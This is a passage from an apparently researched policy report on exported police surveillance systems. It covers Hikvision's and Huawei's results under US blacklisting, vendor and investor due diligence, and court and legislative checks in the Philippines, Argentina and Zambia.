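Profits did worse than sales, with net profit falling from 21.5% of revenue in 2019 to 12.9% in 2024 before recovering to 15.3% in 2025. Replacing American parts may have added to costs, but the overseas business does not look like the main cause of the decline. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of products and services) was 46% in 2024, compared with 43% in China.

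### Chips and replacement parts

Hikvision began preparing a year before the ban, stockpiling important parts and considering replacement designs, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral in October 2019. It had already moved towards Chinese components but still relied on Intel, ON Semiconductor and Texas Instruments, especially for more advanced chips. Huang Fanghong, a senior vice president, said most American suppliers were still doing business with the company legally and without special licences. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimated that as much as 80% of its sales were insulated from the ban, but expected local replacement parts to perform less well.

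Five years later there was little sign of a general shortage. Hikvision sold 245 million units in 2024, 8% more than in 2023. These sales figures don't show whether the restrictions on American chips made its best products worse. Most street cameras can use older chips, while the servers that search millions of faces benefit more from advanced ones, so the blacklist may have limited the quality of face recognition more than the number of cameras.

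Huawei suffered more because the 2020 rule covered chips made outside the United States. Its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand, and was back at 862 billion by 2024. Most of this revenue came from phones and telephone networks, so the totals are a poor measure of its police-system sales.

The United States still enforces the 2020 rule. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security fined the German company Bosch about $36 million, Miller & Chevalier report. Two German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and automotive software for Huawei without American licences. They had made the products in Germany, but with equipment and microcontrollers that counted as products of American technology.

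The rule could also have hurt camera makers that bought chips from Huawei. *China's Surveillance Giant Hikvision's Shares Up 11% Thus Far in 2020* (Platonov, 2020) describes Hikvision as closely tied to Huawei's network of companies, including its chip subsidiary HiSilicon. But HiSilicon's surveillance chips were still appearing in new products in October 2026, when the FCC blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter that contained them. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that HiSilicon markets its chips as "designed for the surveillance market" and that they can detect faces. The devices may have used old stock, so they don't prove that HiSilicon has replaced everything it lost.

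### What else changed Hikvision's sales

Hikvision faced several problems at once, which should have affected different parts of its business. A shortage of American chips would probably reduce sales both in China and abroad, and the pandemic also disrupted both. Weak demand from Chinese governments and property developers would mainly reduce domestic sales, while other countries' bans would reduce overseas sales.

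In the first half of 2020, overseas sales grew 8.6% while domestic sales fell 1.5%, according to Platonov. In 2024, overseas revenue rose 10%, domestic revenue barely changed, and revenue from the group that serves China's public sector fell 12%. The company blamed pressure on government spending and property investment in China. This pattern fits weak Chinese demand better than a shortage of chips.

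Hikvision's American sales were already falling before the October 2019 listing. The United States then provided about 5% of the company's revenue, according to *Hikvision Admits USA Sales Falling*, by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM. That was less than a fifth of its overseas revenue. The procurement ban Congress passed in 2018 is a likelier cause of the decline than the Entity List, because it came earlier and directly discouraged buyers. Dahua agreed in early 2024 to sell its American business. Britain told government departments in 2022 to stop installing Chinese-made cameras at sensitive sites, and Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business in 2025. Both governments cited security.

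Hikvision warned in 2019 that the listing itself might drive away foreign customers, so some of these losses may be indirect effects of the blacklist. The total cost can't be determined from the company's accounts. If overseas revenue would otherwise have grown by 20% a year, it would have reached 40.4 billion yuan in 2024, and all the restrictions together would have cost Hikvision about 8.5 billion yuan in revenue that year. Dahua, the most obvious company to compare with Hikvision, was added to the list on the same day, so its results can't show how a similar Chinese camera maker would have done without being listed.

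The evidence rules out a large fall in Hikvision's total foreign sales. The Entity List made some components harder to get and may have reduced profits, but it did not stop the company from expanding in the markets where governments buy most safe city systems.

### Cutting off a customer after delivery

A vendor has more direct power over a particular police force than a blacklist does, because the vendor can refuse to renew software licences, withhold updates, recall technicians or stop sending spare parts. If face recognition software checks for a valid licence, searches could stop overnight when the licence expires, but cameras without a maintenance contract fail gradually.

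Two companies outside the safe city trade have stopped serving some customers over abuse of their technology. The US Commerce Department put Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment that inspects internet traffic, on the Entity List in February 2024 because Egypt had used its technology for censorship and mass monitoring. Sandvine announced that it would leave dozens of undemocratic countries, including Egypt, and the department removed it from the list that October. In February 2025 the Israeli company Cellebrite stopped some Serbian customers from using its phone-extraction tools, after Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used them on journalists and activists.

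Sandvine's case suggests that a blacklist can change a vendor's foreign sales if the vendor is listed for those sales and can get off the list by ending them. Sandvine also had customers in democracies to protect. Hikvision and Huawei have large markets in China and in countries that ignore American bans, so the same threat would probably influence them less.

Commercial disputes suggest what would happen if a safe city system lost its vendor. Lahore's disputes with Huawei and the end of Nairobi's maintenance contract both contributed to the loss of many cameras, but neither network shut down completely. A government determined to find a few opponents might still be able to do so with a partly working network.

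Local repair firms could also keep a system running, since they would still know how to repair the cameras even if the vendor told them to refuse a customer. Hikvision had 115 authorised maintenance partners in more than 70 countries, according to UHRP (2023), a briefing by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, and by 2024 the company counted more than 400 authorised service stations abroad.

Residents would suffer much of the harm from a complete cut-off, because many command centres also handle emergency calls. If the shared servers fail, an operator may be unable to locate a caller whose house is on fire or send the nearest ambulance. Withholding security updates would also make it easier for hackers to steal records of residents' movements.

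A vendor could avoid much of this harm by disabling face recognition, watchlists and searches of old footage while maintaining emergency calls and security updates. Engineers would have to separate these functions when they build the system, and the contract would have to define what counts as abuse and who decides. Without such terms, a vendor that suspends service risks a lawsuit or the loss of its remaining payments. A state bank that financed the system also has a reason to keep it working, because the government may be less willing to repay the loan if the cameras stop working.

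## Due diligence by vendors, lenders and investors

A vendor can suspend face recognition for an abusive police force only if it prepared to do so before the sale and can find out how the police use the system. Human rights due diligence is supposed to ensure both. Banks and shareholders can also insist that vendors meet these two conditions, because vendors and their customers depend on outside money.

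### What a serious check involves

The usual standard is the non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 2011. Under the principles, as summarised by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2020), a company should have a policy commitment, a process for finding and preventing harm, and a way to put right any harm it causes or contributes to. If a customer uses the company's product to do harm, the company should try to prevent or reduce that harm even if it did not contribute to it. How far it should go depends on its influence over the customer, the severity of the abuse and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

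The principles cover every industry. In September 2020 the US State Department (2020) turned them into advice for companies that sell surveillance technology to foreign governments. The advice can be applied to a hypothetical sale in which a police force asks for 2,000 cameras, live face matching and software to search stored video. Its officers have arrested 12 journalists in the past two years.

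The vendor first checks the record of the police force buying the system, not just the country's general reputation, and asks embassies and local press groups how officers found the 12 journalists. It also asks who else will receive the camera feeds, since an intelligence agency may be connected to the same command centre.

The vendor's lawyers then read the laws on surveillance and find out whether courts enforce them. If the police arrested the journalists under a law against "false news", a contract that only requires lawful use would let them use the system to make such arrests again. The contract has to name the forbidden uses, such as searching for people because of their reporting or their presence at a protest.

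Engineers can make some abuses harder, for instance by leaving out the ability to search stored video. The State Department suggests that sellers remove risky functions before a sale, use licence keys that need periodic renewal, and reserve the right to end the contract if, in their sole judgment, the customer is misusing the product.

Enforcing these terms requires an audit, which is hard to do well. Suppose the police run 50,000 face searches a year and 20 of them target journalists. An auditor who reads 500 searches at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and would have to read about 5,400 to raise the chance to 90%. Comparing every logged search with photographs of known journalists would work much better, but it would require creating a database of journalists' faces, which an independent auditor would have to keep from both the police and the vendor.

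Journalists also need a safe way to complain to the vendor without going through the police. The State Department recommends that a seller who receives a credible complaint investigate it and, in the meantime, disable the product remotely or limit upgrades and support. In a safe city system, the vendor should disable only the face searches, so that people can still call an ambulance.

Given this record, the vendor should refuse to supply face recognition unless the police accept the audit and the suspension clause. It could still sell them radios or an emergency call system. The police may well reject the terms and go to a competitor, but their refusal would be useful evidence of what they wanted the system for.

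### What the American guidance and the EU directive reach

The American guidance covers sales to governments and use after delivery. It applies to sensors, biometric identification and data analytics even if the maker never intended them for surveillance, so it covers street cameras. It advises sellers to repeat their checks before renewing a licence and after political changes in the buyer's country, which would include a coup like Myanmar's. It also advises them to report publicly on their checks at least once a year.

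The guidance is voluntary, however, and addresses American businesses, so Huawei and Hikvision can ignore it. A seller who finds a warning sign is expected to look further, but not necessarily to stop the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) refers exporters to the guidance when they apply for licences, but most street cameras do not need a licence.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will be binding, but it covers less of the problem. The original 2024 law applied to companies with at least 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Companies from outside the EU are covered only if their turnover within it exceeds €1.5 billion, according to the law firm Noerr. Member states have until July 2028 to write the rules into national law and will apply most of them from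 26 July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

Hikvision would probably fall below the EU revenue threshold. In 2024, more than 70% of its overseas revenue came from developing markets, so it earned at most about 9.6 billion yuan (€1.2 billion) in all developed markets combined. Huawei is much larger and would pass the threshold if as little as 1.4% of its revenue came from the EU.

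Even a company above the threshold has little duty to check what a police force does with its cameras. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* describes a duty to look for harm in a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chains of activities". After a product leaves the factory, the 2024 directive limits that chain to businesses that distribute, transport or store it for the company. The chain therefore excludes a police force that only uses the product.

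The directive may still cover the actions of a vendor's own staff. If a covered company's employees helped officers read an opposition politician's private messages, as Huawei technicians allegedly did in Uganda, the harm would arguably come from the company's own operations. The directive could therefore cover hands-on help to the police but not the sale of the equipment.

### IBM in Davao

IBM's sale to Davao City in the Philippines shows how much a basic check could have found. In June 2012, IBM agreed to upgrade the city's police command centre for 128 million pesos, just over $3 million. Three years earlier, Human Rights Watch had reported that death squads in Davao were killing drug dealers, petty criminals and street children, in some cases with the help of police or officials. Rodrigo Duterte, who later became president, had been mayor for most of the period of the killings. When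 IBM signed the deal, his daughter Sara was mayor and he was vice mayor.

The system placed police cameras on a digital map and labelled people and vehicles by size, colour, speed and direction. Operators could search old footage for someone who matched a description. In The Intercept's *Inside the Video Surveillance Program IBM Built for Philippine Strongman Rodrigo Duterte* (2019), police and city security officials said the system had helped them in Duterte's campaign against crime and drugs. Emmanuel Jaldon, who ran the city's emergency call centre, considered the search tool the most useful part for anti-drug operations. Human rights activists said they had documented at least 213 death squad killings from 2013 to late 2016, while the system was in use.

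No named witness or document connects the system to a particular killing. A former army consultant, who spoke anonymously, said only that he could not rule out a connection. But due diligence concerns foreseeable harm, and the risk in Davao was public. In 2012 the Philippine ombudsman found 21 Davao police officers "remiss in their duty" for failing to solve the killings. Sayaji Shinde, who worked on the sale for IBM, said the allegations were "not in the news at all during those days". An American official whom IBM had briefed on the project, and who spoke anonymously, did not see how the company could have missed them.

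IBM's human rights statement cites the UN Guiding Principles, but The Intercept found no discussion of human rights risks in Davao in IBM's annual reports and securities filings from 2012 to 2016. IBM may have checked the buyer privately, but if it did, it has not said what it found or why it went ahead with the sale.

IBM later said that it used "rigorous processes" to avoid harmful business, had supplied nothing to the Davao centre since 2012 and had never supplied face recognition there. The 2012 date is hard to reconcile with the centre's opening in June 2013, when an IBM executive said the company would "continue to support" the city's plans, according to Philstar (2013). IBM declined to tell The Intercept whether it had serviced the system after 2012.

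The denial about face recognition may be true in a narrow sense. A 2015 promotional video shows an IBM tool called Face Capture collecting images of pedestrians' faces, which is different from matching faces with names, and Jaldon said the city never formally deployed the tool. But a vendor that supplies searchable pictures of faces has done much of the work needed for recognition. Davao replaced IBM's program with its own software in 2016, which left IBM with little to withdraw.

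### The review that Hikvision commissioned

In 2017, Hikvision won five contracts for police projects in Xinjiang, worth about 1.86 billion yuan in total. In 2019, as the United States considered sanctions, the company hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, to review them. This is Hikvision's best-known review. It covered domestic projects, not exports, but it is one of the few reviews by a major camera vendor that outsiders know much about.

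In its report for 2020, Hikvision published one sentence of the findings from Prosper's review. According to that sentence, the review found no intent to take part in abuses, no sign that Hikvision "knowingly or intentionally committed human rights abuses itself" and no wilful disregard. The company repeatedly cited Prosper's work when critics raised human rights abuses.

Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) describes a leaked recording in which Prosper tells Hikvision's Australian business partners that his team read about 5,000 pages "line by line". The contract for Moyu county worried him most, because it named Uyghurs as a group to focus on and called for surveillance of religious sites. He said his team had told Hikvision, "We're not going to absolve the company." The team did not think Hikvision was responsible for the abuses, but it said the company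 had missed warning signs in its own contracts.

Prosper also said that Hikvision built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government would use them. The contracts make this hard to accept. They committed Hikvision to operate and maintain the systems for 11 to 21 years, according to the Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co Ltd from investment* (2020). The Moyu project included about 35,000 cameras and face recognition at 967 mosques, and two of the projects included surveillance of detention camps.

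The review was also narrower than the Guiding Principles, under which a company can contribute to abuse without intending it. A finding about intent therefore does not settle whether Hikvision should have signed the contracts. A check before 2017 could have stopped the company from bidding, but by 2019 the systems were already being built or in use.

Hikvision's later promises have a mixed record. In 2020 it said its products could no longer identify ethnic minorities, but The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported that it was still selling cameras that could. Reuters (2024) reported that the company ended the five Xinjiang contracts in December 2024. The United States had added the five subsidiaries holding those contracts to the Entity List in March 2023.

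### Lenders

A bank that pays a vendor in stages could hold back a payment until the police publish rules for their watchlist, appoint an auditor or separate the camera feeds from the intelligence service. It could also lend for radios and emergency calls but not for face recognition. The published terms of the loans to Nigeria, Mauritius, Uganda and the Philippines contain no such conditions, although secret clauses may exist.

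China Eximbank's published guidelines, from 2007, require assessments of a project's environmental and social effects, including pollution and the resettlement of residents. These checks suit dams and roads, but a camera network can pass them easily because it displaces nobody and produces little pollution.

Commercial banks have no better record in the known deals. The public conditions of the Standard Chartered group's loan to Uganda concerned repayment and insurance. The 2024 EU directive would not change much, because it does not require banks to check what their borrowers do with the money.

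### Norway's fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, publishes more of its reasons for selling shares than most investors do. An independent Council on Ethics investigates companies, and Norges Bank, the central bank, decides whether to sell the shares. In 2019 the council began looking for companies whose surveillance systems had helped governments commit murder, torture or arbitrary detention, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2022* (2023).

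Its first major case was Hikvision. At the end of 2018, the fund held 0.32% of the company's shares, worth 954 million kroner. When the council sent questions about Xinjiang, Hikvision described Prosper's review instead of answering them directly. It admitted that the review had found "several deficiencies and weaknesses" in its compliance system, but did not mention them in the one sentence it later published. The council recommended exclusion in January 2020 and rejected Hikvision's defence that it had meant no harm.

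The bank never ruled on the recommendation, and Hikvision left the portfolio without a formal exclusion. In September 2020 the bank told the Council on Ethics that the fund no longer held any Hikvision shares, and the council withdrew its recommendation four days later.

Norges Bank announced on 15 December 2022 that it had excluded Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance software company, from investment, as the Council on Ethics had recommended. Journalists and human rights groups had linked Cognyte's business to abusive governments in countries including South Sudan and Azerbaijan. Most of these links dated from when Cognyte was still part of Verint, an American company. Cognyte replied that it sold its products for lawful purposes and could not fully protect itself against misuse. The council's *Recommendation to exclude Cognyte Software Ltd from investment* (2022) calls the company's answers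 about prevention "superficial" and notes that its annual report treated human rights mainly as a risk to its reputation.

Selling shares puts little direct pressure on a vendor. The fund owned 0.87% of Cognyte, worth 79 million kroner, and selling that stake only moved it to other investors. Foreign shareholders have even less influence over Hikvision, since a Chinese state company owned about 42% of it in 2018, and Huawei has no publicly traded shares to sell. The council's published reports may have been its most useful work, because they gave other investors and customers evidence.

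That source of information has shrunk because interim rules have stopped the council from recommending exclusions since 7 November 2025. It now sends risk assessments to Norges Bank and does not publish the results, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The change followed a political dispute over the fund's investments linked to Israel, not over surveillance companies.

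In October 2026 a government committee proposed that Norges Bank should normally try to influence a company first and sell its shares only if that fails. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that exclusions and the reasons for them would remain public. Engagement could achieve more than a sale if the bank asked for specific changes, such as audit clauses in police contracts. Hikvision's and Cognyte's evasive answers suggest that the bank would often also need to threaten a sale. The interim rules apply until parliament decides.

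### Refusals and withdrawals

Refused sales are hard to count because vendors rarely announce them. Microsoft disclosed one in April 2019, when its president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House rated "not free". He did not name the country, so outsiders cannot check whether it bought a similar system from another vendor.

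| Company | What it did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Refused a citywide face recognition sale, announced in 2019 | An internal decision about human rights risks |
| Hikvision | Said in 2020 that it had removed ethnic recognition | Criticism and US blacklisting |
| Sandvine | Announced in 2024 that it would leave dozens of countries | US blacklisting |
| Hikvision | Ended five Xinjiang contracts in December 2024 | US blacklisting of the subsidiaries involved |
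| Dahua | Agreed to end or leave five Xinjiang projects in December 2024 | US blacklisting in 2019; the company gave no reason |
| Cellebrite | Cut off some Serbian customers in February 2025 | A report by Amnesty International |

Only Microsoft acted before a sale. The others changed course after outsiders had exposed or punished them, in some cases years later. These cases may understate how well private checks work, because successful checks leave no scandal to report. But the cases give little reason to expect vendors to find and stop abuse by themselves.

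Dahua said it would stop operating the projects and dispose of the assets, according to Reuters' *China's Dahua Technology to exit projects in Xinjiang*. Even after a vendor ends a contract, surveillance can continue if the police keep the cameras and find another company to maintain them.

### Why a vendor may prefer not to know

Police often keep watchlists and search records on their own servers, for reasons that can be legitimate. A vendor may therefore know that its cameras work without knowing whom the police are using them to find. If it sold through a distributor, it may not even know which agency has them.

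Checking for abuse can be expensive for a vendor. Suppose a maintenance contract earns it $5 million a year, and there is a 30% chance that the police are abusing the system. An audit costs $200,000 and would detect any abuse, in which case the vendor would have to leave. The audit's expected cost is $1.7 million, which is the fee plus 30% of $5 million. Without an audit, journalists have a 10% chance of exposing any abuse, so the overall risk of a scandal is 3%. On financial grounds alone, the vendor should pay for the audit only if a scandal would cost it more than about $57 million.

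Rules that depend on what a company knows can strengthen this incentive. The Council on Ethics holds a company responsible if it actively contributed to abuse or knew of it and did nothing, and the EU's export rules require exporters to notify officials once they are aware of intended misuse. A company that avoids learning about its customers can hope to escape both rules. The council tries to prevent this by also asking what a company must have known. In the Cognyte case, it quoted David Kaye, the former UN special rapporteur, who wrote that surveillance companies "cannot seriously claim to lack insight into the repressive uses" of their tools.

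Vendors say that lawful use is the customer's responsibility. Huawei took this position when reporters asked about Ecuador. Hikvision told investors in 2019 that it had to obey the laws of countries like China and "respect their views on human rights". Shinde defended the Davao system as a tool for responding to emergencies such as fires.

This argument has some merit. Nobody elected Huawei or IBM to supervise a police force, and even a democratic government might reasonably refuse to let a foreign company read its search logs and switch off its software. An independent auditor in the buying country would be a better supervisor than the vendor, provided the auditor can work safely.

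The argument is weakest where the law permits the abuse, as when police arrest a journalist for publishing "false news". It also applies more strongly to some vendors than others. A company that adapts the software for the police, trains the operators and maintains the system for 20 years can notice abuse and make it harder, while a factory that sells boxed cameras through a distributor has little control over their use.

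## Laws, courts and public pressure in the buying countries

An auditor in the buying country can supervise the police only if local law gives the auditor access to the system and a court will enforce that right. Unlike vendors and exporting governments, parliaments and judges there can also refuse to pay for a safe city system or order the police to switch off its face matching.

### From the budget to the courtroom

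Legislators can intervene first, when the government asks for money or for approval of a loan. Their vote has little effect if work has already begun, as it had in Uganda.

An open tender lets competitors and journalists see the price of a system and the functions the police want. Li (2026) reports in *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* that Zambia's procurement authority approved Huawei's contract for a national data and internet programme only after the government had signed it. Officials knew that Huawei's prices were inflated but raised no formal objection because the president wanted the project. One item, an email system for 12,000 users, cost nearly $2.5 million, or about $200 per user.

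Before the cameras start working, a data protection assessment should establish what the police will collect, who else will receive it and how long they will keep it. A regulator can then demand changes. None of the 11 African countries in the Institute of Development Studies' 2026 research assessed the risks to human rights beforehand, according to the law firm CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026).

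Once the system is running, the law can limit the watchlist to people with outstanding arrest warrants. Police could still search stored video for someone not on the list, so those searches need a judge's permission too. An auditor can check whether police follow both rules by comparing the system's records with court records.

If these checks fail, people can go to court to have the system suspended or to claim compensation. Compensation is harder to win, because someone police stop in the street may never learn that a camera flagged them, and they can't prove it without the search log. CMS notes that prosecutors in the 11 African countries have won few cases with surveillance footage, so judges also have few chances to examine the systems.

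### The Philippine Senate tries to withhold the money

In January 2019, Philippine senators tried to stop the 12,000-camera Safe Philippines project by adding provisions to the national budget that would block payment for it, as Inquirer's *Senate blocks funds for China CCTV project* (2019) reported. Chinese loans were to cover most of the cost, but the Philippines had to pay a share that Manila Bulletin's *Huawei project hits snag in Philippines* (2019) put at nearly $80 million.

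The main provision barred spending from a reserve part of the budget on public video surveillance if the supplier posed a serious security risk or had been involved in hacking or data leaks. Ralph Recto, the senator who led the opposition, complained that the government had done too little study and consultation. A resolution in the Senate of the Philippines noted that the Chinese embassy had sent the government a shortlist of recommended Chinese contractors in July 2018, four months before the award. The senators were mainly worried about Chinese spying. Their provision would have allowed the same cameras from a supplier they trusted, however the police used them.

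President Duterte vetoed the provision when he signed the budget in April 2019, so it never took effect. According to BusinessMirror's *Duterte vetoes budget restriction on funding* (2019), he argued that it limited his constitutional power to agree to foreign loans.

Routine administrative checks had more visible effects than the Senate's vote. The planning authorities wanted a radio frequency permit and signed agreements with the cities. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer’s credit*, only 16 of 18 local governments signed, and the loan shrank from $337 million to $276 million. Davao and Makati were left out, although the loan agreement allowed the government to add them later.

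The government signed the loan in June 2021, more than two years after the veto. In May 2022 an interior department official announced that the project had stopped indefinitely because it lacked access to funds. If the contract price had stayed at $397 million, the loan would have been about $121 million short, which may explain the lack of funds. AidData could not establish whether the bank had suspended or cancelled the loan. The Senate's opposition may have slowed the project, but there is no evidence that it caused the halt.

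### What a judge found in Buenos Aires

Judges in Buenos Aires achieved more. In 2019 the city began checking faces from its street cameras against CONARC, Argentina's national database of wanted people. The local company Danaide won the contract six minutes after the tender opened, according to Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina’s justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition*. The recognition algorithm reportedly came from the Russian company NtechLab, but the judge who investigated the system could not find out who had supplied it.

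The errors soon became public. In 2019, police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola as he left a train station and accused him of a robbery hundreds of miles away, in a place he had never visited, according to The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024).

In 2020 the Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA), a digital rights group, challenged the system through an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting basic rights. A lower court refused to suspend the system, but ODIA won on appeal. The case went to another judge, Roberto Gallardo, who ordered the suspension in 2022, as La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reports.

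Gallardo inspected the city's monitoring centre and then asked for a list of the people in CONARC and a list of the people whose biometric data the national identity registry had sent to the city. The police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, according to *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires* (2023) by CELS, a human rights organisation that joined the case. CONARC listed only about 40,000 people, so the police had requested data on nearly 190 people for each person wanted. A technical examination then found 15,459 people in the face search system who were not in CONARC. City law allowed searches only for people in that database or named in a court order.

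The rule limiting the watchlist had existed since the system began, but it had little effect until a judge with the power to demand records compared the lists.

The city got Gallardo removed from the case in July 2022, but his successor, Elena Liberatori, ruled in September that the way the city had implemented the system was unconstitutional. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* describes her decision as one of very few to treat privacy as a collective right as well as an individual one. A claim limited to Ibarrola's arrest might have won him damages without revealing the millions of other queries.

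The appeals court upheld Liberatori's decision in April 2023. It set conditions for restarting the system but did not ban face recognition. The city had to have working oversight bodies, investigate whether the software affects some groups differently, and tell the public how the system operates. In February 2024 a court kept the system off because the parties had not agreed how to audit it, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*.

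Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) reports that the system was still off in 2026. It also reports that the system was in use in 2019 and 2020, so Gallardo's order probably prevented a restart rather than interrupting daily searches. Still, a suspension of more than four years is a substantial result. It has lasted because the judges required the city to prove that the system had proper oversight before using it again, so any delay in arranging an audit keeps it off.

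### Face searches that the ruling did not stop

The court case concerned one system for finding fugitives with live cameras. Argentine authorities have since bought other ways to identify people. In 2025, city prosecutors, the national security ministry and the city government all acquired licences for software from Clearview AI, an American company. The software compares a photograph with more than 70 billion images collected from public websites. The ministry paid $33,500 for its licence, far less than a camera network costs.

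The ministry told Amnesty International that federal police use face recognition only on evidence from active judicial investigations, with court authorisation, and that a specialist reviews the result. These rules, if followed, give officers much less freedom than live matching would. But the ministry would not name its suppliers, and Amnesty could not establish how any of the Clearview licences were used.

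Official assurances about other equipment have proved unreliable. In September 2025 the security minister, Patricia Bullrich, said the ministry's new drones were not meant for public demonstrations, but television footage from that March had already shown federal police flying one at a protest outside Congress. In a police video published in February 2026, officers said the drones' zoom made it easier to recognise faces in the images afterwards.

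Argentina has a data protection law and its constitution protects privacy, but the government has widened police and intelligence powers by decree. One decree allows federal police to monitor open social media without a judge's permission. Another classes all national intelligence activities as covert. The city refuses to disclose where its cameras are, citing public safety. Campaigners would need that information to bring another case like ODIA's.

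The suspension also applies only in the capital. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reports that similar systems were advancing in several other provinces at the end of 2025.

### Closing an office and disconnecting a camera feed

Public exposure can work faster than a lawsuit. In February 2020 Costa Ricans learned that a data unit in the president's office could obtain confidential personal information from other public bodies. The government abolished the unit within days, prosecutors raided the presidential offices, and officials resigned. The unit had no cameras and depended on a decree and access to other agencies' databases, both of which a government can withdraw at once. A safe city system is harder to undo, because a city that closes its command centre still has thousands of cameras and often a loan to repay.

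In 2018, Ecuador's President Moreno replaced the intelligence secretariat, which received the camera data, with a new agency after accusations that the secretariat had spied on opponents. Reporters still found intelligence officers watching the police cameras the following year. To keep a reformed intelligence service off a camera network, a government also has to remove the service's access and check that it stays removed.

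### No adequate remedy in 11 countries

The Institute of Development Studies found that none of the 11 African countries it studied gives people an adequate way to obtain redress for errors or abuse involving these systems, ADF reports. Almost none has a law specifically on public cameras, face recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update. "Adequate" is the researchers' judgment, and a victim might still be able to sue under a constitution or a general privacy law, but would usually have no independent regulator to help obtain the records.

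Zimbabwe's cities are installing cameras that can recognise faces and number plates, but legal experts say no specific law authorises mass surveillance of public places, according to CITE's *Zim’s AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns*. The country does have a general law, the Cyber and Data Protection Act, but critics quoted in NewsDay's *Zimbabwe is installing AI traffic cameras* say it lacks the independent oversight needed to stop officials from using traffic cameras to watch political gatherings.

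The institute's researchers recommend laws that define permitted uses, limit how long vendors can keep data and require a judge's approval for some monitoring. They also want independent oversight bodies and simple ways to seek redress. Police in Buenos Aires broke a clear written limit on the watchlist, which shows why oversight matters. Jili warns that new laws can make matters worse, because governments often use legislation to legitimise surveillance.

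### Controls may be weakest where abuse is likeliest

Courts and a free press may work best in countries whose governments were already unlikely to abuse the systems. The Carters found that Huawei projects did less harm in democracies with stronger institutions, which fits this explanation as well as the more hopeful one, that the institutions limited the harm.

Suppose 50 buying countries have strong institutions and 50 have weak ones. Without any controls, 10 governments in the first group and 30 in the second would use their cameras against opponents. If domestic controls stop eight of the 10 but only three of the 30, a researcher who studied only the countries with strong institutions would report a success rate of 80%. Across all 100 countries, the controls would prevent 11 of 40 cases, or 28%, and 27 of the remaining 29 would be in countries with weak institutions.

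The real cases partly support this pessimism. Duterte, whose city had a long record of death squad killings, could veto the Senate's restriction. In Argentina and Costa Rica, prosecutors or judges could investigate the government. But police in Buenos Aires illegally searched for thousands of people, so democracies need controls too. Domestic law therefore prevents some abuse, but it is a poor substitute for export controls where the president can overrule parliament or the judges.

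A country can also move from one group to the other while its cameras stay in place.

### Zambia's inherited cameras

Zambia seemed to move in a hopeful direction in August 2021, when Hakainde Hichilema defeated President Lungu, whose party had boasted about tracking down critical bloggers with Huawei's help. The new government inherited an unfinished ZTE surveillance system that an earlier government had ordered in 2013 without an open tender. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* (2022) reported that the home affairs minister, Jack Mwiimbu, considered the system too expensive and said his government would never have started it. He kept it because it was 98% complete. If spending had kept pace with construction, cancelling it would have saved only about $4 million.

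The government treated other projects differently, cancelling the unspent part of a Chinese loan for Huawei's data and internet programme to reduce its debts. Li found that officials' reservations about Chinese digital projects mainly concerned costs, debt and procurement, not the technology. A new government that objects to the price has little reason to switch off cameras its predecessor already bought.

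Replacing officials can make an inherited system harder to supervise. By one estimate, Hichilema's government had removed more than 300 civil servants, including 76 directors. Many of the new officials told Li that they knew little about the earlier digital projects and had inadequate records of them. Several agencies, including the police, prisons, immigration and the anti-terrorism centre, can use the ZTE system's command centre, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026).

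Zambia's Data Protection Act of 2021 applies to the police, and its commissioner can investigate complaints. The act also gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. That right may help little against a safe city system, because the police can say that an officer, not the software, decided to stop someone. In July 2026 Zambia still had no specialised independent body to oversee the system's AI.

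The rules for phones are more detailed. A judge can authorise law enforcement officers to intercept communications, but the president can add to the list of people who count as such officers (Mukena, 2026). The Global Network Initiative's *Scrutinizing Zambia’s New Cyber Law Regime in the Shadow of RightsCon* reports that a 2025 law put Zambia's cyber security agency under the president's general direction. The interception rules cover calls and messages, but not matching faces in the street against a watchlist.

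A bill on public cameras could have filled this gap. *The Closed-Circuit Television Public Protection Bill No. 1 of 2025* (ZambiaLII, 2025) would have defined the national command centre's functions, set up a committee for it, required licences for cameras and restricted covert filming. Parliament passed the bill, but Hichilema refused to sign it in February 2026 and sent it back, saying it risked intruding on people's private lives (Lusaka Times, *HH Declines to Sign CCTV Bill, Citing Privacy Concerns*, 2026). Mwanza, a critic of the bill, told Lusaka Times (2026) that it gave the authorities broad powers to install cameras without clear limits.

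The president's refusal stopped a flawed law but left the cameras on. Police in Zambia can keep using their system while parliament debates, whereas in Buenos Aires disagreement over safeguards keeps face matching off.
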